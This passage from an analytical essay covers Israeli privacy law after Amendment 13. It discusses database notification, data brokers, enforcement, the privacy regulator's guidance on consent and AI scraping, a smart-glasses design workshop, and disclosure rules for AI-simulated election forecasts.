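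In arguing for notification, the regulator said it could not find dangerous databases if most companies no longer had to register. A notice covers a database's purpose, the kinds of data it contains, whether the data go abroad and the main security risks. The regulator also wanted companies to state how they had obtained consent, or what else authorized the processing. The committee refused because every company would have needed a lawyer to answer. The notice therefore lacks the most useful detail for judging whether the processing is lawful.

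Aridor Hershkovitz had answered the same argument when the regulator used it to defend registration. She told the committee in December 2023 that an organization can keep its databases below the threshold and process data undisturbed. She prefers impact assessments and privacy officers, which make an organization examine the risks before it starts. The EU abandoned its general notification duty because it was costly and did not always improve protection. Opponents of registration also pointed out that countries with such a duty tend to be poorer and less democratic, but that does not show that registration fails.

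Her alternative would probably improve the conduct of companies that take the law seriously. It would do less to help the regulator find those that don't, because a company that skips its impact assessment will not report it. A short notice and a serious assessment could serve different purposes, and the case for abolishing notification is weaker than the case for adding assessments.

Data brokers are a better subject for registration, because most people don't deal with them directly and may not know they exist. The committee discussed a register like California's. Aridor Hershkovitz notes that a registered broker there can omit a separate privacy notice if its registration explains how people can opt out of the sale of their data. The Israeli registration duty applies to bodies whose main purpose is to collect data and pass it on, so a retail chain that sells its customer list when it closes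 is not a broker.

Amendment 13 left people affected by automated decisions with their existing rights to see and correct their data and to receive notice. It did not add the right to an explanation that the 2019 draft and Kariv's bill had included. Aridor Hershkovitz considers the law inadequate for the age of artificial intelligence and wants the next reform to balance fundamental rights against innovation and security.

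### Enforcement so far

According to the Chambers guide, in 2024 the regulator handled 282 supervisory files and 224 reports of severe security incidents, and inspected 175 organizations in sectors such as financial technology and mental health. The regulator was therefore active before it gained its new powers. The guide also lists, among the early enforcement actions, a fine of 70,000 shekels against the telecommunications company HOT, which is small compared with the new maximum.

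Officials have also said they will enforce the regulator's guidance as if it were statute, which is close to what the committee feared. For example, the regulator's July 2025 draft on privacy officers requires organizations to consult the officer and to give reasons if they reject the advice, although Amendment 13 contains neither duty. Aridor Hershkovitz welcomes the rule, which matches European practice, but doubts that it fits the committee's intentions.

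Private lawsuits may matter as much as fines. Dvash expects the new damages to encourage them, because plaintiffs sought damages without proof of harm in all but one of 293 privacy judgments over a decade. Aridor Hershkovitz is less hopeful, because a plaintiff may have to show that a company broke a technical duty such as registration, and must first ask the company to comply and wait up to 90 days.

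The committee hoped that individual claims could replace class actions, which it thought lawyers had abused. Courts have meanwhile narrowed class actions. In 2025 a district court rejected a class action against Meta on behalf of people who did not use its services but whose data it had allegedly collected through other websites. The court held that they were not Meta's customers. On that reasoning, each of them would have to sue individually, and the new damages are capped at 10,000 shekels per violation.

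## Artificial intelligence, smart glasses and election forecasts

Amendment 13 gave the Privacy Protection Authority strong powers but few clear rules on which uses of data are lawful. In 2025 the authority began to fill the gap with its own draft interpretations of the law, first on consent and then on artificial intelligence. Aridor Hershkovitz and Shwartz Altshuler objected to both drafts. They had long asked for much of what the authority wanted, but they thought only the Knesset could grant it.

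### The statement on consent

The authority published its draft on consent in February 2025. It treated the notice the law requires as a minimum, to which companies would have to add any further relevant details (Ravia and Hammer, *Israeli Privacy Authority Clarifies Consent Under Privacy Law*, 2025). (Haim Ravia had worked on the 2019 bill.) The authority also discouraged companies from treating a customer's failure to object as agreement. It warned that "dark patterns", designs that manipulate people into agreeing, could make consent invalid, especially in employment and essential services (law.co.il, *Israeli Privacy Authority Clarifies Consent Under Privacy Law*, 2025).

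In a letter of March 23, Aridor Hershkovitz and Shwartz Altshuler praised the draft as thorough and shared its aim of bringing Israeli protection up to the European level, but they objected that the statute did not support the draft. At the hearings on Amendment 13, officials had said that consent, notice and new rights for data subjects would wait for a later amendment. The committee had also rejected the pair's proposals for a wider duty of notice and for special conditions on consent by minors. They therefore concluded that the Knesset had left the gaps in Amendment 13 deliberately, which Israeli lawyers call a "negative arrangement", and that the regulator had to respect that choice.

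They also thought the authority had misread the existing law by treating legal authorization as a second basis for processing data, alongside consent. They argued that authorization is only a defense, which people can raise once they face a claim or a charge. A company with a legal basis knows in advance that it may use the data, while one relying on a defense has to wait and see whether a court or the regulator agrees.

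The argument from the Knesset's silence is strong on minors and notice, where the committee turned down specific proposals. It is weaker on the right to withdraw consent, because officials had postponed that subject rather than rejected it, and the authority could cite a 2014 Supreme Court judgment that consent to a serious infringement of privacy is not always final. The pair replied that rulings on the old law may no longer be relevant, but Amendment 13 did not rewrite the consent requirement. The authority also had some basis for demanding fuller explanations where one side has much more power, since an employee may reasonably need to know more than a shopper before consent counts as informed.

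The authority issued the final statement on February 25, 2026. It kept the stricter approach to unequal relationships and the possibility of withdrawal, so the pair's objections on those points failed. The statement still allows implied consent, despite fears raised by the draft, according to AYR's *Israel’s Privacy Authority Issues Landmark Guidance on Consent* (2026). For example, according to Gornitzky's *Israeli Privacy Protection Authority Publishes New Guidance on Obtaining Consent* (2026), continuing to browse a website after seeing the necessary information will generally count as consent if the use of the data is reasonably connected to the service. The authority expects active consent for unexpected profiling or uses unrelated to the service.

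Lawyers disagree about how far the statement goes. Gornitzky describes withdrawal of consent as possible "in certain cases", with companies advised to consider each request. Barnea Jaffa Lande's *Israel's Privacy Protection Authority Issues Position Statement on Consent* describes a right to withdraw at any time. Ravia and Hammer (2026), in *Israeli Privacy Regulator Issues Position Paper on Valid Consent*, add that pre-ticked boxes and general notices may now produce "suspicious consent", which leaves the company to prove that people understood and agreed. The pair's worry about legal certainty looks reasonable when Gornitzky and Barnea Jaffa Lande describe the right to withdraw so differently.

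The final text also uses the phrase "legitimate interest" four times, while the draft did not use it. AYR explains that the authority uses it only within the law's defenses. A company that infringes privacy without consent must be able to point to the legitimate interests that justified the infringement and show that it was proportionate. This is close in substance to the balancing test the pair wanted as a legal basis, but a company still cannot rely on it in advance. None of the law firms connects the change to the pair's letter.

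### The guidance on artificial intelligence

Israel has no general AI statute. Since December 2023, government policy has been to let each regulator handle AI in its own field, preferably through flexible tools such as voluntary standards. The pair took no position on this approach in either of their 2025 letters.

The authority set out its part of this policy on April 28, 2025, in draft guidance on how the Privacy Protection Law applies to AI systems. It said the law covers any model that stores or processes personal data, in training or in use. Organizations would have to tell people how a system works, what risks it poses, what kinds of data it uses and where the data come from, and in some cases that they are talking to a bot. Someone who found an error in a system's output could sometimes demand that the algorithm be corrected, if nothing else would prevent the error from recurring.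 Organizations would also need rules for employees who enter personal data into tools such as ChatGPT.

The strictest part concerned scraping, the automated collection of data from websites. Scraping personal data to train a model would violate privacy unless the people concerned had given informed consent, and posting something publicly would not usually count as consent. For example, a developer could not train a facial recognition system on names and photographs people had posted on a social network. Social networks would have to take adequate steps to prevent unlawful scraping and immediately report any that occurred as a severe security incident.

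Aridor Hershkovitz and Shwartz Altshuler replied on August 3. They first objected that the authority had treated AI as a single thing. A bank, for example, might train a model on thousands of old loans and use it to predict whether a new applicant will repay. The old loan records are personal data, and the prediction is about a particular applicant. But the trained model is a mathematical representation of patterns, and the pair doubted that it is a "database" under the law. They also doubted that every inference is personal data.

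The draft was more careful than their criticism suggests. It covered only models that store or process personal data, and the government report it quoted on inferences referred to conclusions about a specific person. It would be wrong to exempt all models as mere statistics, because a trained model can retain fragments of its training data, which attackers can sometimes extract. The pair were right that the authority had not explained how to decide whether a given model falls under the law.

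They also said the authority should distinguish between levels of risk. It recommended an impact assessment before any use of AI, especially high-risk uses, but offered no scale for deciding how much scrutiny a system needs. They pointed out that the same recommendation would apply to software that forecasts a shop's stock and to software that decides which hospital patients to treat first. That December, a government team on AI in finance recommended a risk-based approach for that sector, according to Morrison Foerster, an American law firm.

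Aridor Hershkovitz had suggested part of the purpose rule's present wording during the hearings, but she and Shwartz Altshuler now called the rule archaic and recalled that they had tried and failed to replace it with the GDPR's more flexible version. The authority wanted stricter notice and consent when a company uses data in ways that people would not reasonably expect. They answered that reasonable expectations are irrelevant under the Israeli rule. A delivery company may not train route-planning software on its customers' addresses if it never listed that purpose, even if no customer would be surprised. Companies therefore have a reason to list every purpose they can think of.

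On scraping, they argued that the authority was in effect abolishing implied consent for AI without replacing it. Developers cannot realistically ask everyone whose data appear online for consent. The pair warned that if developers left out Israeli data, global models would represent Israelis poorly and might be biased against them, and Israeli AI innovation could come to a halt. The duty to block scrapers might also strengthen the social networks' exclusive control over their users' data.

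The last point is persuasive, since a network that keeps others out can still train models on the same posts. The warning about bias is more speculative, because the pair cite no evidence for it and foreign developers may ignore the Israeli regulator. The pair also don't explain when scraping should be lawful. Training facial recognition on holiday photographs is much like ranking children from preschool footage, their own example from 2019. A legal basis other than consent would still need a test to distinguish acceptable scraping from the kind they had warned about.

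They again proposed legislation, with more legal bases and a right to withdraw consent. Without it, they wrote, the authority was trying to change the law on its own, which it had no power to do. The authority does not appear to have published a final version of the guidance. In July 2026 it issued recommendations to the public on the personal use of AI agents, which can carry out tasks as well as answer questions, and warned that these abilities increase the risks to privacy, security and human control. Aridor Hershkovitz has no known publication on catastrophic risks from AI or on humans losing control of it.

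### Smart glasses and phygital spaces

The regulator's drafts dealt mainly with organizations that process data, but smart glasses also let individuals collect data about strangers in public. In 2024 two Harvard students demonstrated this by combining smart glasses with facial recognition to look up personal information about metro passengers.

Aridor Hershkovitz studied such devices in a year-long project with designers from the University of Applied Sciences in Potsdam and the Bezalel Academy of Arts and Design in Jerusalem. The Volkswagen Foundation, a German research funder, paid for the project. The team published a white paper in February 2025 and an article in the journal *Internet Policy Review* that November. The team uses the term "phygital space" for a physical place overlaid with digital information and sensing.

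The glasses can record other people through cameras and microphones, and some can also monitor the wearer. Their sensors can follow eye movements and measure pupils and heart rate, and the results can be used to guess a person's mood (Shwartz Altshuler, Müller and colleagues, 2025, in *IPPSO*). According to the white paper, responsibility for this recording and monitoring is spread among the companies that make the hardware, software and content, which makes it hard to decide who is liable.

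The team wanted to turn "privacy by design", the principle that engineers should build protection into a product from the start, into something designers could use. The lawyers and designers had trouble understanding each other at first, and one designer asked for "a table of examples". Shwartz Altshuler then wrote a short story about a shopping mall where everyone wears smart glasses, and Aridor Hershkovitz made a table that matched events in the story to existing legal rules, mainly from EU law, including the GDPR and the AI Act. Team members also visited streets, playgrounds and restaurants, and imagined what would go wrong if people there saw digital layers.

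They then held three workshops, in Berlin, Jerusalem and Potsdam, for designers, legal scholars, policymakers, technologists and students. *Governing phygital spaces* (Shwartz Altshuler, Aridor Hershkovitz and colleagues, 2025) does not give the number of participants. The settings were a transport hub, a mall's dining area, a seaside day center for elderly people and a piazza. Participants listened to a recorded introduction, found their place on a map of the scene and invented a character, such as a regulator, an executive or an activist. They acted out the conflicts that followed, using 18 cards that named imaginary functions like "social blocking". The workshops ended with a discussion of the legal questions.

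The team sorted the results into five kinds of interaction:

| Interaction | A scene from the workshops | Related recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Between people | A worker replays an argument, and a coworker insists that the glasses misinterpreted it | Limits on AI-generated memories |
| With a space | An activist projects protest messages in a train station, and the guards' glasses flag them as disruptive | Coordination between local authorities and the platforms that control digital layers |
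| With reality | A pedestrian sees fake news banners and misleading road signs | Checks on political, historical and scientific content, and a ban on hiding hazards |
| With a machine | Glasses take over to warn of an oncoming vehicle but otherwise leave decisions to the wearer | No separate measure |
| With a platform | A child's glasses promote unhealthy food against a parent's wishes | No separate measure, though labels on sponsored content would apply |

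These categories are more a way of organizing the material than a finding. The white paper has no separate heading for interactions with reality, and the article elsewhere mentions a sixth category, a person's relation to herself, that is not in the final list.

The team developed what they call the "ethics of interactions" from these scenes. It draws on the ethics of care, a school of moral philosophy associated with Carol Gilligan and Joan Tronto that starts from people's dependence on one another. Most privacy law is based on the idea that individuals make rational decisions about their own data. The team wants regulators to also consider how a device changes relations between people, who is more vulnerable in a given setting, and what happens to those who don't wear the glasses. They present this as an addition to privacy by design. Their approach continues the 2019 bill's argument that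 individual control cannot protect people from what others reveal about them.

One of the workshop scenes shows how hard it is to turn this idea into rules. A tourist's navigation glasses wrongly label a police officer as a tour guide, so he walks up and asks her questions. Her glasses, which are set to flag unusual behavior, wrongly mark him as suspicious, and neither knows what the other sees.

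The team recommends that glasses display personal data or a facial recognition tag only if both people agree. If a "tour guide" label counts as such a tag, this rule could prevent the first mistake, because the officer would not have agreed to it. It would do little about the second, because police are unlikely to ask people for permission before flagging them. The tourist would need other protection, such as a limit on what police glasses may infer or a duty to check before acting. The mutual consent rule is also a surprising choice for two scholars who have long criticized consent. On a busy street it could mean hundreds of requests an hour, and workshop participants came up with the phrase "consent fatigue".

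The proposed right to opt out of recording and tagging also has a technical problem, because the glasses must recognize that a passer-by has opted out. If they do this by checking her face against a list, she has to give her biometric data to the kind of system she wants to avoid. A signal from her phone might work without a list of faces, but only if she carries the phone and manufacturers agree to respect the signal.

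Limits tied to particular places are easier to defend, because they don't depend on consent. The team would restrict profiling in schoolyards, and advertising and behavioral tracking in hospitals and religious sites. The recommendation that overlays at historic sites be "fact-based" is more difficult, because somebody has to decide what the facts are. In one workshop scene, a tourist's glasses showed a version of history that suited the local government, which might well also be enforcing the rule.

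The article also claims that regulators have yet to address how ordinary people can use mass surveillance tools against each other. This is less true of Israel than of the EU, whose laws the team used. Israel's data rules exempt databases kept for personal use, so they may not cover someone who identifies strangers out of curiosity, but the older half of the statute already applies between individuals. If courts are willing to treat facial recognition as one of the intrusions listed there, that half could matter more for smart glasses than the half that Amendment 13 expanded.

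Workshops of this kind are good at revealing conflicts that a lawyer reading a statute might miss. In the tourist scene, for example, the harm comes from two devices that each seem harmless alone. But workshops cannot show how common such conflicts will be or how people will behave once they are used to the glasses. The participants found a lot to worry about, which is unsurprising because the organizers asked them to assume that everyone wears the glasses and opened with recordings about dilemmas such as biometric surveillance in a playground. Shwartz Altshuler and colleagues did not run an ordinary consultation to test their claim that role-play brings out vulnerabilities that such consultations rarely expose.

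The results also sometimes leave it unclear whether an event happened or was invented. The article describes a waitress who was upset to learn of an app that could make deepfake-like images of her. She appears to be a real participant in one place, but her story is listed elsewhere among the scenes that participants acted out. Her distress would be evidence of how people react to such an app only if she was real, because a lawyer playing a waitress would just show what the lawyer expects.

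### Elections in 2026

In March 2026 Aridor Hershkovitz and Shwartz Altshuler wrote again about the link between privacy and democracy in *פרטיות ובחירות: לקראת בחירות 2026* ("Privacy and Elections: Toward the 2026 Elections"), a paper on voter privacy.

In another 2026 article, *Polymarket and Synthetic Simulations: Election Forecasts That Are Not Polls*, they and Guy Lurie, a colleague at the institute, discuss forecasts that can look like opinion polls in a headline. Polymarket is a website where people bet on future events, and the price of a bet serves as an estimate of how likely the event is. In a synthetic simulation, an AI model answers questions as many invented voters. Neither method requires surveying real voters. The three want disclosure rules extended to such forecasts.

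The usual poll disclosures, such as sample size and margin of error, would not be enough. A simulation can have as many invented voters as its maker likes, and going from one thousand to ten thousand would shrink the calculated margin without bringing the forecast any closer to what real voters think. It would be more useful to know which model produced the answers, what voter data it used and how well the method had predicted earlier elections. For a betting market, readers would need to know how much money was behind the price, because a few large bets can move a small market.
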